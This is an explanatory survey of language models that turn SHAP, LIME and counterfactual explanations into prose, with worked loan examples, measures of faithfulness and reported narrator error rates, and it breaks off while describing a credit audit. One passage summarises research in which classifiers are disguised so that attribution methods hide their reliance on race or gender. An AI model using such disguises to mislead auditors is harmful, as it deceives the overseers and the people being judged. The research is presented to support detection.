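# Language models that narrate other methods' explanations, and the risk of unfaithful narration

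## What is a narrated explanation, and how is one produced?

A narrated explanation is a short text in which a language model describes why a different model made a particular prediction. A separate procedure, called an explanation method, supplies the reasons as numbers, and the language model is only supposed to turn them into sentences that a loan applicant, a doctor or a fraud analyst can read. The *prediction model* is the model whose output needs explaining, such as a classifier that scores credit applications. The *source explanation* is the output of the explanation method. The *narrator* is the language model that puts the source explanation into words, and the *narration* is the text it writes.

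### Why prediction models need explaining

A small decision tree needs no separate explanation because a reader can follow its branches by hand. Nobody can do that with a neural network or an ensemble of a thousand trees, and good test results do not show whether such a model works for good reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly, but an explanation of one prediction traced it to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

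The explanation method LIME makes many altered copies of an input and runs the prediction model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients show how much each feature counted for or against the prediction near that input.

A list of this kind, with one signed number per input feature, is a *feature attribution*. Most narration systems start from a feature attribution called SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

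For example, a hypothetical bank uses a model to predict the risk that an applicant will default. The average predicted risk is 0.22. For one applicant the model predicts 0.61, and SHAP divides the difference as follows.

| Feature | This applicant | Average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 30,000 | 10,000 | +0.24 |
| Credit history | 2 years | 6 years | +0.12 |
| Housing | renting | – | +0.08 |
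| Income | 48,000 | 45,000 | −0.05 |

The value for feature *i* comes from this formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features and *S* is any subset that excludes feature *i*. The term *v(S)* is the expected prediction when only this applicant's values for the features in *S* are known. The bracket is therefore the change in the expected prediction when the value of feature *i* also becomes known. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*, so the SHAP value is the average change over all the orders in which the features could become known.

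The averaging matters because features interact, so a feature's contribution can depend on the order in which the features are filled in. Suppose the bank's model used only loan amount and credit history. Filling in the loan amount first raises the expected risk from 0.22 to 0.42, and the short credit history then raises it to 0.58. In the opposite order, the credit history raises it from 0.22 to 0.30, and the loan amount then raises it to 0.58. The loan amount therefore contributes 0.20 in the first order and 0.28 in the second, an average of 0.24. The credit history contributes 0.16 and 0.08, an average of 0.12.

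Whatever the order, the steps lead from the average prediction to the actual one, and so the SHAP values always add up:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{|F|} \phi_i$$

The prediction equals the average prediction, φ₀, plus the SHAP values of all the features. For the applicant, 0.22 + 0.24 + 0.12 + 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.61. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives the game theory term, additivity. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have both this property and two others: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

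According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), that proof shows the values are unique only for a given *v*, and the theorem leaves the choice of *v* open. When the method treats income as unknown for an applicant who rents, it can average over the incomes of renters or over those of all applicants. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the first average but often compute it with the second, which is easier and assumes that the features are independent. Two correct programs can therefore give different SHAP values for the same applicant and model.

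The other common source explanation is the *counterfactual*, a version of the input changed, usually as little as possible, so that the prediction model gives a different decision. An example is the same application with a smaller loan.

### From the numbers to the text

The first two steps of the pipeline, the prediction and the source explanation, need no language model. The third step is selection, because a SHAP table has a row for every feature and few readers want all of them. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) sorts the features by absolute SHAP value, so that strong negative contributions rank alongside strong positive ones, and keeps the top few. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) keeps four. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), which describes a system for spotting money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds),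 keeps 10 of 280 SHAP values. All 280 values together add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, but the ten that remain generally do not. The bank's model avoids this problem because it has only four features and can keep them all.

The narrator is then given a prompt, and the one Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used is typical. It opens with the goal, a summary of how SHAP works, and a description of the dataset and of what the model predicts. A table follows, in which each row lists a feature's name, its SHAP value, its value in this case, its average over the training data and a short description. The prompt then gives the predicted probability, followed by rules on format and content. The narrator must write a coherent story of about ten sentences, without lists or tables. It must make clear how important each feature was and in which direction it pushed the prediction,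 and briefly suggest why it might have had that effect.

Other prompts give the narrator less information. Zytek and colleagues supply triples of feature name, value and contribution, a note on how to read them, and a sentence of context. They control the style with examples instead of rules, by having a user write three to five sample narrations for the narrator to imitate. The triples contain no averages, so the narrator has no evidence for calling a value high or low. Yet one of the hand-written samples describes a house's material rating as "lower-than-average".

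For the loan applicant, a correct narration could run as follows.

> The model predicts a 61% risk of default for this applicant, compared with an average of 22%. The loan amount contributed most. It was 30,000, against an average of 10,000, and raised the predicted risk by 24 percentage points. A credit history of 2 years, where the average is 6, added 12 points, and renting added 8. An income of 48,000, above the average of 45,000, lowered the predicted risk by 5 points.

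A reader can trace every statement in these four sentences to the table or to the two predictions, and the features appear in order of importance. The text doesn't say why a short credit history should raise the risk, because SHAP values contain no such reasons. A narrator following the content rules of Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues would have supplied one, perhaps that a short history gives a lender little evidence of reliable repayment. Such an *added reason* comes from the language model's general knowledge. It may well be true of borrowers, but nothing in the source explanation shows that it is why the prediction model behaves as it does.

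Designers disagree about whether to ask the model to add reasons that the attributions don't contain. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) distinguishes narratives from descriptive texts, which only put the attributions into words, and lists cause-effect mechanisms among the four properties of a narrative. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, write explanations of medical risk scores and restrict causal claims from the outset. The first approach produces a better story, but a SHAP table contains no mechanisms, so the model has to take them from elsewhere.

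### From templates to groups of agents

Programs turned attributions into text before large language models could. *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning* (Forrest, Sripada and colleagues, 2018) put LIME's output for a refused credit application into fixed sentence patterns, from the most influential feature to the least. The program also did some arithmetic, reporting a LIME value of −0.409 for a current account in debit as 40% of the whole decision. Templates are rigid and every text sounds alike, but they cannot invent anything, so developers still choose them. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, fills templates with phrases such as "a large complex structure" and avoids language models so that the text stays faithful to the Shapley values.

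The next narrators were small language models. Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei, in *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, collected 700 descriptions of attribution charts from eight computer scientists, kept the 469 that passed a manual check, and trained the models BART and T5 on them. They replaced the names of features and classes with placeholders such as F9 and C2, and software put the real names back afterwards. The models' input therefore didn't show that F9 was the alcohol content of a wine, which left little opportunity for them to add a reason from general knowledge. In a sample of 30 cases, between 25% and 42% of BART's sentences, depending on the version, still contained an error or made no sense. Sentences about unnamed groups ("all the remaining features...") had the highest error rate, with roughly half to nine-tenths of them wrong.

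GPT-4 made training unnecessary. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) described the task in a prompt and supplied either a SHAP table or a counterfactual. They called the results XAIstories, and most of the lay readers they surveyed found the SHAP-based ones convincing. The texts were far more fluent than BART's, but not always accurate. In the paper's own example, the table lists a rejected loan applicant's housing as "rent", but the narration places the applicant "in their own house". Explingo followed in 2024, using GPT-4o, the user-written samples and a second language model that grades the narrations.

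The systems of 2025 and 2026 divide the work among several agents, which are separate calls to a language model, each with its own role and instructions. *MAINLE* (Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues, 2025) used four agents, but none had the role of finding and correcting errors. Later designs added that role. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) sends each draft to an evaluator that compares it with the SHAP table, then returns the errors to the narrator for another attempt. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) pairs an explaining model with a verifying one and applies the pair to five explanation methods. One of these methods produces heatmaps over images. The narrator works from words, so software first converts the heatmaps into text with a small fixed vocabulary ("top-left",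 "center").

Musicco and colleagues start from a fixed record of the prediction, the SHAP values and the permitted claims. Agents use this record to plan, write and review separate versions for patients, clinicians and data scientists, with at most two rounds of revision. Some systems also let a language model choose the explanation method. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that pick a method to suit the user's question, where feature importance can help answer a "why" question but a "why not" question needs a counterfactual. Simpler systems are also still in use, such as the money-mule system, in which one language model writes for the fraud analysts, who rate the texts from time to time.

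### What narration is not

Someone who asks a chatbot why it gave a certain answer also gets an explanation in prose, but that explanation is another output of the same model, produced without an explanation method. Musicco and colleagues note that language models are known to produce plausible explanations that misrepresent the factors behind a decision. A narrator instead describes another model and works from a source explanation, so a third party with the same source can check the text line by line. *A Survey on Explainable AI Narratives based on Large Language Models* (Silvestri, Vineis and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the narrator's task as translation.

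A language model can also guess at another model's reasons without any source explanation. Martens and colleagues tested this as a baseline by giving GPT-4 the input and the prediction but not the counterfactual. In one example, an image classifier had labelled a photograph of a lighthouse "missile". Without the counterfactual, GPT-4 suggested that the lighthouse's long shape against the sky looked like a missile. That guess was sensible, but the counterfactual showed that blurring a cloud was enough to change the label. Given this information, GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a launch. The test of the classifier showed that the cloud affected the label, but GPT-4 added the resemblance to a trail as a reason.

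Another approach, between guessing and narrating, is to show the language model many of the classifier's predictions and have it infer a rule from them. *MaNtLE*, by Menon, Zaman and Srivastava, does this for classifiers that work on structured data. The language model has evidence about the classifier's behaviour, but it draws the conclusion as well as wording it, so a reader who doubts the text has no table of attributions to consult and has to check it against the classifier.

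## What does it mean for a narration to be faithful?

A narration can be wrong because the narrator misreports the source explanation or because the source explanation misdescribes the prediction model. A narration is *faithful to the explanation* if its statements about the features match the source explanation, and *faithful to the model* if those statements accurately describe how the prediction model behaves. A source explanation can also be judged by whether it is faithful to the model.

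Anyone who has the source explanation can check the first layer by comparing the narration with it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues do this with three scores. Rank agreement is the share of mentioned features that the narration ranks correctly by importance. Sign agreement is the share of mentioned features given the right direction of effect, and value agreement is the share of stated feature values that are correct. Suppose a narration of the bank's table is correct except that it ranks renting above the short credit history. Two of the four features are then out of place, so rank agreement is 50%, while sign and value agreement are both 100%.

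The second layer can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody can look up how a large model reasoned, so researchers test the model's behaviour instead. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. By that standard, reading the bank's explanation should help someone guess the model's prediction for a similar applicant with a smaller loan. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such tests are proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

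Plausibility is separate from both layers. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They argue that human ratings measure only plausibility, because raters don't know how the model reasoned. If they did, they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

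They also want faithfulness measured by degree. An explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs. It is more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task or group of inputs.

### Four combinations for one applicant

In the bank's model, a higher income lowers the predicted risk when everything else stays the same. The SHAP table reflected this, with −0.05 for the applicant's income and +0.24 for the loan amount. Suppose a different SHAP program returns +0.05 for income and +0.14 for the loan amount, and leaves the other two values unchanged. The sign for income is now misleading, but checking the total would not reveal this, because the table still adds up to the prediction of 0.61.

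| SHAP value for income | The narrator writes | Faithful to the explanation? | True of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | "Income lowered the risk" | Yes | Yes |
| −0.05 | "Income raised the risk" | No | No |
| +0.05 (misleading) | "Income raised the risk" | Yes | No |
| +0.05 (misleading) | "Income lowered the risk" | No | Yes |

Comparing the narration with the attribution table reveals the error in the second row but not the one in the third. In the fourth row, the narrator has "corrected" the attribution, so the comparison marks a true statement about income as an error. Narrators sometimes made this kind of correction when Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues deliberately reversed the signs in SHAP tables, restoring the more sensible direction. The texts in the first and fourth rows are identical, so a reader who sees only the narration cannot tell the two cases apart.

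The fourth narrator was right only by luck, though, because it never examined the model. If the bank's model had learned to treat higher incomes as riskier, +0.05 would be accurate, and a narrator relying on general knowledge might make the same change. The text would then hide a defect that the bank needs to know about. Similarly, the explanation showing that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" looked absurd but was useful because it was accurate.

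### How correct arithmetic gives a misleading table

Correlated features can make the table misleading even if the code has no errors. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model uses only income and loan amount and adds their effects. This applicant's loan amount then adds 0.24 to the average risk of 0.22, and their income subtracts 0.05, so the model predicts a risk of 0.41.

The result depends on how the program averages over an unknown feature. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call an average over all applicants interventional, and an average over only those who match in the known features observational. For a model that simply adds up its features, the interventional approach gives

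$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where β is the model's coefficient for the feature, *x* is the applicant's value and μ is the average. The results are +0.24 and −0.05, which match the model.

For the observational approach, suppose people with higher incomes tend to take larger loans. Those who borrow 30,000 earn 55,800 on average, and those who earn 48,000 borrow about 11,700 on average.

If the loan amount comes first, it adds 0.24, but it also suggests an income well above average, which subtracts 0.18, for a net change of +0.06. Learning next that the applicant earns only 48,000 raises the expected risk by 0.13. If income comes first, it subtracts 0.05 but suggests a slightly larger loan, which adds 0.02.

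| Order | Income | Loan amount |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount first | +0.13 | +0.06 |
| Income first | −0.03 | +0.22 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +0.05 | +0.14 |

The value for income is positive because this applicant earns little for someone who borrows so much. That is true of the bank's customers, but the model itself lowers the risk for an income of 48,000 whatever the size of the loan.

Observational values can even assign importance to a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but the observational approach still gave it importance because it correlates with features that the model did use.

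Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) conclude in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the interventional approach is right. Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose. In a test on real loans, they replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the feature that had the highest SHAP value. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. In a test on gene data, the observational ranking found more of the genes behind a simulated drug response. A narration for a loan applicant is about the bank's model, so the interventional approach suits it better. However, that approach can involve querying the model about combinations of features that never occur in reality.

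SHAP values also depend on the baseline, meaning the cases that the method compares the input with. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives an example in which the model adds four numbers and the input is 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against a baseline of zeros, the SHAP values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against 100 random cases with values between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. Both sets are correct, even though every sign has changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore counts dependence on the baseline as a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present one result as the only right one. A narration that says "income lowered the risk" is likewise incomplete unless it names the comparison. The applicant's income of 48,000 lowers the risk compared with all applicants, but it could raise the risk compared with approved applicants, who may earn more.

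Some critics object to Shapley values themselves. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which exact Shapley values give weight to a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction and no weight to a relevant one.

### Disagreement and manipulation

The choice of explanation method also matters. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Their measures included rank and sign agreement, which Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues later adapted for narrations. For a neural network that predicted reoffending, 10 of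 the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top features in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images, so the amount of disagreement varies with the type of data.

In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey by Krishna and colleagues, practitioners described an arbitrary rule for choosing between explanation methods, such as picking a favourite, or admitted to not knowing what to do. A developer who builds a narration system chooses a method once, and readers of the text never learn that another method might have produced a different explanation. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reports that SHAP and LIME largely agreed on which features mattered in a credit model but not on their order.

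Two methods can disagree and both be right, because they measure different things. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes a LIME coefficient as a local slope, whereas a SHAP value depends on how far the applicant is from the baseline. For example, an applicant might earn 42,000, which is 3,000 below the bank's average. The slope for income is negative because earning more lowers the risk, while the SHAP value is +0.05 because this applicant earns less than average. A narrator could correctly write "higher incomes lower the risk" from the first number and "this income raised the risk" from the second. A narrator that confused the two numbers could write something false even though both explanations are accurate.

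Someone can also manipulate attributions on purpose. LIME and SHAP probe a model with artificial inputs, which the model may treat differently from real people's data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided by race or gender alone and disguised them so that both methods usually gave a harmless feature as the main reason. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. A review of later work, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), reports that such deception remains possible as long as an auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model. Detection is improving. The evaluation measure in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones in every test. A narrator has no such check, so if it reports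 every number in a manipulated table correctly, it passes the deception on to the reader.

### Should studies assume that the source explanation is correct?

Most studies of narration judge faithfulness by comparing the narration with the explanation it describes. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues say that they do this, and add that their scores measure faithfulness to the model only if the SHAP table is itself faithful. The evaluator in He and Martens's system reports any mismatch with the SHAP table as a faithfulness error. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) uses the term "plausible falsehood" for a reasonable-sounding statement that contradicts the SHAP output. By that definition, the narrator in the fourth row wrote a falsehood, although the sentence is true of the model. He and Martens's system would return the text with instructions to reverse the sign, which would make the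 sentence false of the model.

There are still good reasons for the assumption. It separates the narrator's errors from those of the explanation method, so a developer knows which one to fix. It provides an exact standard, which the second layer lacks. It is also safer, because a narrator allowed to contradict the table will sometimes contradict an accurate finding about a badly behaved model.

The objection is that readers take a narration as a statement about the model. A loan applicant who reads "your income raised the risk" thinks it describes the bank's model and has probably never heard of SHAP. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. Pratama and Tseng call an attribution "evidence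 about a model, not a transcript of it", and point out that anything built on it inherits its noise.

An experiment in *DISSOLVR* (2026), which describes a system for predicting how well chemicals dissolve, illustrates the difference between the two meanings. The researchers used the same prompt to generate narrations for a trained model and for an untrained one with random settings. The two sets of narrations agreed very little, and the researchers concluded that the narrator was strictly faithful to the evidence it received. The result shows that the narrator was not just reciting general chemistry. It doesn't show that the narrator reported the evidence correctly, since a text can change with its input and still contain errors. The experiment also didn't test whether the SHAP values and other evidence accurately described the model.

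The assumption that the explanation method works is therefore sound for comparing narrators, but too weak to support assurances to readers about the model. A study that makes this assumption measures faithfulness to the explanation, and it is worth using that full phrase rather than just "faithfulness". A claim about the model needs separate evidence that the explanation method works for that model, and a statement of the method and baseline.

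### Where added reasons fall

Neither layer can confirm an added reason, such as the suggestion that a short credit history gives a lender little evidence of reliable repayment. The SHAP table has no entry for it. Experiments on the model can show how the prediction changes with the length of the history, but that pattern would look the same whatever the reason behind it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues therefore leave added reasons, which they call assumptions, out of their faithfulness scores and treat them as a matter of plausibility. As a result, a narration can score 100% on rank, sign and value even if half of its text was never checked for faithfulness.

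Data about borrowers could support the added reason only as a claim about the world, not as an account of the system. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) separates factual errors from unfaithful accounts of a system. Its example of an unfaithful account is the explanation that *The Bourne Identity* was recommended because it is a spy film like others the user enjoyed. It is such a film, but the system recommended it because people with similar tastes had liked it.

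Researchers also confuse how a model behaves with what is true of the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) even defines faithfulness as how well an explanation reflects the true relationships in the data. Li simulated credit scores from a known formula and trained several accurate models on them. The SHAP value for length of credit history ranged from 27.7 to 35.4 across the models, while the formula gave 31.25. Under Li's definition, most of these values are slightly unfaithful, even though each could describe its own model exactly.

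A narration sometimes leaves out the reason an applicant most needs. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, an earlier default had almost no weight of its own, because the lender's internal loan grade already reflected it. A narration based on the attributions would mention the grade and leave out the default. Pratama and Tseng warn that such a notice may describe the model accurately and still mislead the applicant about the decision. A narrator with information about how lenders set grades could add the link between the default and the grade, but that link would have to be checked against the lender's grading rules, which are in neither the SHAP table nor the model.

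## What errors do narrators make with feature attributions, and how often?

Narrators make at least seven kinds of error with a feature attribution. The loan applicant's SHAP table provides an example of each.

| Error | The narrator writes | The SHAP table shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | "Renting mattered more than the short credit history" | Credit history +0.12, renting +0.08 |
| Reversed direction | "The income of 48,000 raised the risk" | Income −0.05 |
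| Wrong value | "A credit history of 4 years raised the risk" | 2 years |
| Omitted main feature | Sentences about credit history, renting and income only | Loan amount +0.24, the largest contribution |
| Feature never supplied | "The applicant's age also raised the risk" | No entry for age |
| Misjudged size | "The loan amount raised the risk slightly" | 24 of the 39 points between the average and the prediction |
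| Contribution described as a real-world cause | "Renting makes people default" | Renting raised the model's prediction |

The rank, sign and value scores measure the first three errors but are unreliable for the rest. If a narrator leaves out the loan amount, every other feature moves up one place and rank agreement falls to zero. If it leaves out income, which comes last, all three scores stay at 100% because they count only the features the narration mentions. If a narration mentions a feature that the prediction model doesn't have, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues exclude it from the calculation.

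Errors about the size of a feature's attribution are hard to score because they depend on tone. In one text that He and Martens examined, the narrator correctly placed a student's past failures last of four features but introduced them with the words "most critically". They found two such cases in 100 narrations. In another text, the "most influential" factor only "slightly boosted" the student's chances. Words such as "slightly", "marginally" and "minor" are so close in meaning that readers may reasonably disagree about which feature the narrator ranks higher.

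The last error is to treat a statement about the model as a statement about the world. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), two variables can be associated in the data without one directly causing the other, for instance because a third factor influences both or because of how the cases entered the dataset. Renters might default more often because they have less in savings, in which case renting itself doesn't cause the defaults. Explanation methods even assign importance to some features that have no true correlation with the outcome.

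### Error rates by model generation

The earliest of these measurements date from December 2024 and cover models released that year. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large narrate 60 predictions, 20 each about football awards, credit applicants and students' results. Each narration covered four features. The researchers ran the experiment four times because the output varied even at the setting that minimises randomness. Rank agreement ranged from 0.82 to 0.98, and sign and value agreement both ranged from 0.96 to 1.00. The models did worst on the order of the features, although the rank score exaggerates this by counting a swap of two features as two errors.

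Members of the research team narrated the same 60 predictions and also made mistakes. Their rank agreement (0.94 to 0.97) was better than most of the models', but their sign agreement (about 0.97) and value agreement (0.93 to 0.95) were not. An automatic check flagged 8 of their 60 texts for a rank or sign error, and 7 of those were either wrong or too ambiguous to settle. The researchers had asked the writers to avoid exact decimals, so rounding may explain some of the lower value scores.

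The models did well partly because a long prompt told them to pay attention to order and direction. With a short prompt containing the same data, rank agreement fell by 0.13 to 0.19, more than the gap of 0.10 between the best and worst models on the long prompt. Sign agreement fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.77–0.92. The models were also given genuine SHAP tables, and they did far worse when the researchers reversed the signs.

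Many narrations can contain an error even when accuracy per feature is high. He and Martens used the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 to narrate 100 predictions from five datasets, again with four features each. Accuracy was 0.900 for rank, 0.958 for sign and 0.990 for value, yet 31 of the 100 narrations contained at least one error. The number varied from 3 of 20 for credit applicants to 8 of 20 for stroke patients and for students. These figures come from the worst of four runs, which He and Martens chose because they needed errors to test a repair system.

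If all the errors were independent, the share of narrations with at least one would be

$$1-(0.900\times 0.958\times 0.990)^4\approx 0.47$$

The product in brackets is the chance that a narration gets one feature entirely right, and its fourth power is the chance that it gets all four right. The predicted share of narrations with an error is therefore 47%, but the observed share was 31% because errors cluster in the same narrations. Across 400 features, the accuracies correspond to about 40 wrong ranks, 17 wrong directions and 4 wrong values, or 61 errors in 31 narrations. Misplacing one feature normally displaces another, so the 40 wrong ranks come from about 20 narrations at most. The true share is probably a little below 31%, since the model that extracted the claims sometimes misread a correct narration.

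When He and Martens raised the number of features in each narration from four to eight, rank accuracy fell to between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on which model extracted the ranks. Sign and value accuracy hardly changed. Part of the drop comes from how rank accuracy is calculated, because moving the last of eight features to the front makes all eight ranks wrong.

He and Martens also scored first drafts by five other models. The newest figures come from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, for which five models each narrated 400 decisions in October 2026. Every decision was unfavourable, either refusing someone credit, a promotion or a place at law school, or sending them to remedial classes. Each narration covered three features in at most 250 words and had to advise the person on what to do next.

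| Model | Released | Results published | Rank (%) | Sign (%) | Value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | December 2024 | 90.4–97.5 | 98.3–98.7 | 96.2–98.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | December 2024 | 87.9–90.8 | 98.3–98.8 | 98.2–98.4 |
| Mistral Large (July 2024) | 2024 | December 2024 | 83.8–86.7 | 98.3–99.6 | 98.1–98.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | December 2024 | 82.0–82.9 | 96.2 | 99.4–100 |
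| DeepSeek-V3, worst of four runs | 2025 | March 2026 | 90.0 | 95.8 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2025 | March 2026 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | March 2026 | 93.0 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | March 2026 | 89.5 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 2025 | March 2026 | 77.0 | 92.8 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | March 2026 | 69.3 | 92.0 | 99.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | November 2026 | 92.4 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
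| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | November 2026 | 90.6 | 94.4 | 99.8 |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 2025 | November 2026 | 80.5 | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 2025 | November 2026 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | November 2026 | 72.5 | 71.2 | 95.5 |

The table can't show whether narrators have improved since 2024, because the three studies used different cases, prompts and numbers of features. In the March 2026 results, each of the five other models also extracted the claims from its own drafts. Llama 3.3 was the least consistent at this, so its low rank score may partly reflect misreading of its drafts.

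Comparisons within the November 2026 study are more reliable because all five models narrated the same decisions. Price predicted accuracy better than release date did. The two most expensive models were the most accurate, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, was more accurate than both Mistral models from December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only model in the table released in 2026, and none of these figures cover the stronger models released since.

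Judging by its scores, roughly 8% to 20% of its narrations still contained an error. About 91 of its 1,200 ranks were wrong. If each affected narration had two or three wrong ranks, 30 to 46 of the 400 narrations were affected. Errors in direction and value were rarer, and would bring the total to about 20% if they all occurred in other narrations.

### Where the errors concentrate

In the November 2026 study, 86% of the wrong directions came from presenting a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this error with 3% of favourable features, while GPT-4o mini and Ministral 14B made it with between 51% and 59%. These two models were wrong about favourable features more often than they were right, even though their overall sign accuracies were 71% and 76%. In the bank's table, income is the feature most exposed to this error because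 it is the only one that lowered the applicant's risk.

Ordering errors were usually milder. In 82% of them, the narrator named the correct three features but in the wrong order. The two smallest models accounted for 91% of the cases in which a narrator moved a minor feature into the top three.

Wrong values were the least common of the three scored errors, but some were serious. GPT-4o mini sometimes replaced an employee's value with the most common value among employees the promotion model had approved, then based its explanation on that value. It wrote that employees who had received job offers from other companies "have had limited external offers". This happened in 6 of 38 cases, and in 20 of 38 when the prompt left out the employee's age, gender and health. A reader could recognise such an error from personal knowledge, unlike a reversed direction.

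Omissions were rare, partly because the narrators had only three features to cover. The three larger models each mentioned at least 99.6% of them, GPT-4o mini 97.0% and Ministral 14B 94.3%. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, weights omitted features by the size of their SHAP values instead of counting them. Over 30 runs, the features its narrations mentioned accounted for 94% of the total size of the SHAP values.

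Much more can be left out when the prompt is written, before the narrator receives it. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, the four features with the largest contributions accounted for 72% of the total on average, so a prompt limited to those four omits more than a quarter. A narration can then cover everything in its prompt and still explain the prediction incompletely.

Features that the prediction model never used appeared mainly in the narrations about students. The prompt stated that the model had not used the student's health, but GPT-4o mini, Ministral 14B and the newer Mistral Large sometimes cited it as a cause of the decision or as a strength. Nearly half of GPT-4o mini's mentions of health presented it as affecting the outcome. In one, it wrote to a student that very bad health "can significantly affect your ability to focus". This sentence cites a feature missing from the attribution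 and makes a claim about causes in the real world, and the rank and sign scores do not capture either problem.

### An audit of one credit decision

Pratama and Tseng examined one narration that contained several of these errors. They had trained a credit model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and used phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model from 2023, as the narrator. They chose a small model because it could run on the same ordinary hardware as the credit model.

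The prompt gave phi-2 the predicted probability of default, a risk level, the applicant's details and the four main drivers of the prediction. Each driver came with a signed number and the word "increases" or "decreases". Pratama and Tseng calculated these numbers by combining SHAP and LIME. The prompt also listed the features that mattered most across all applicants and those to which the model was most sensitive. They set phi-2 to always choose the most probable next word, so the same prompt would produce the same text each time.

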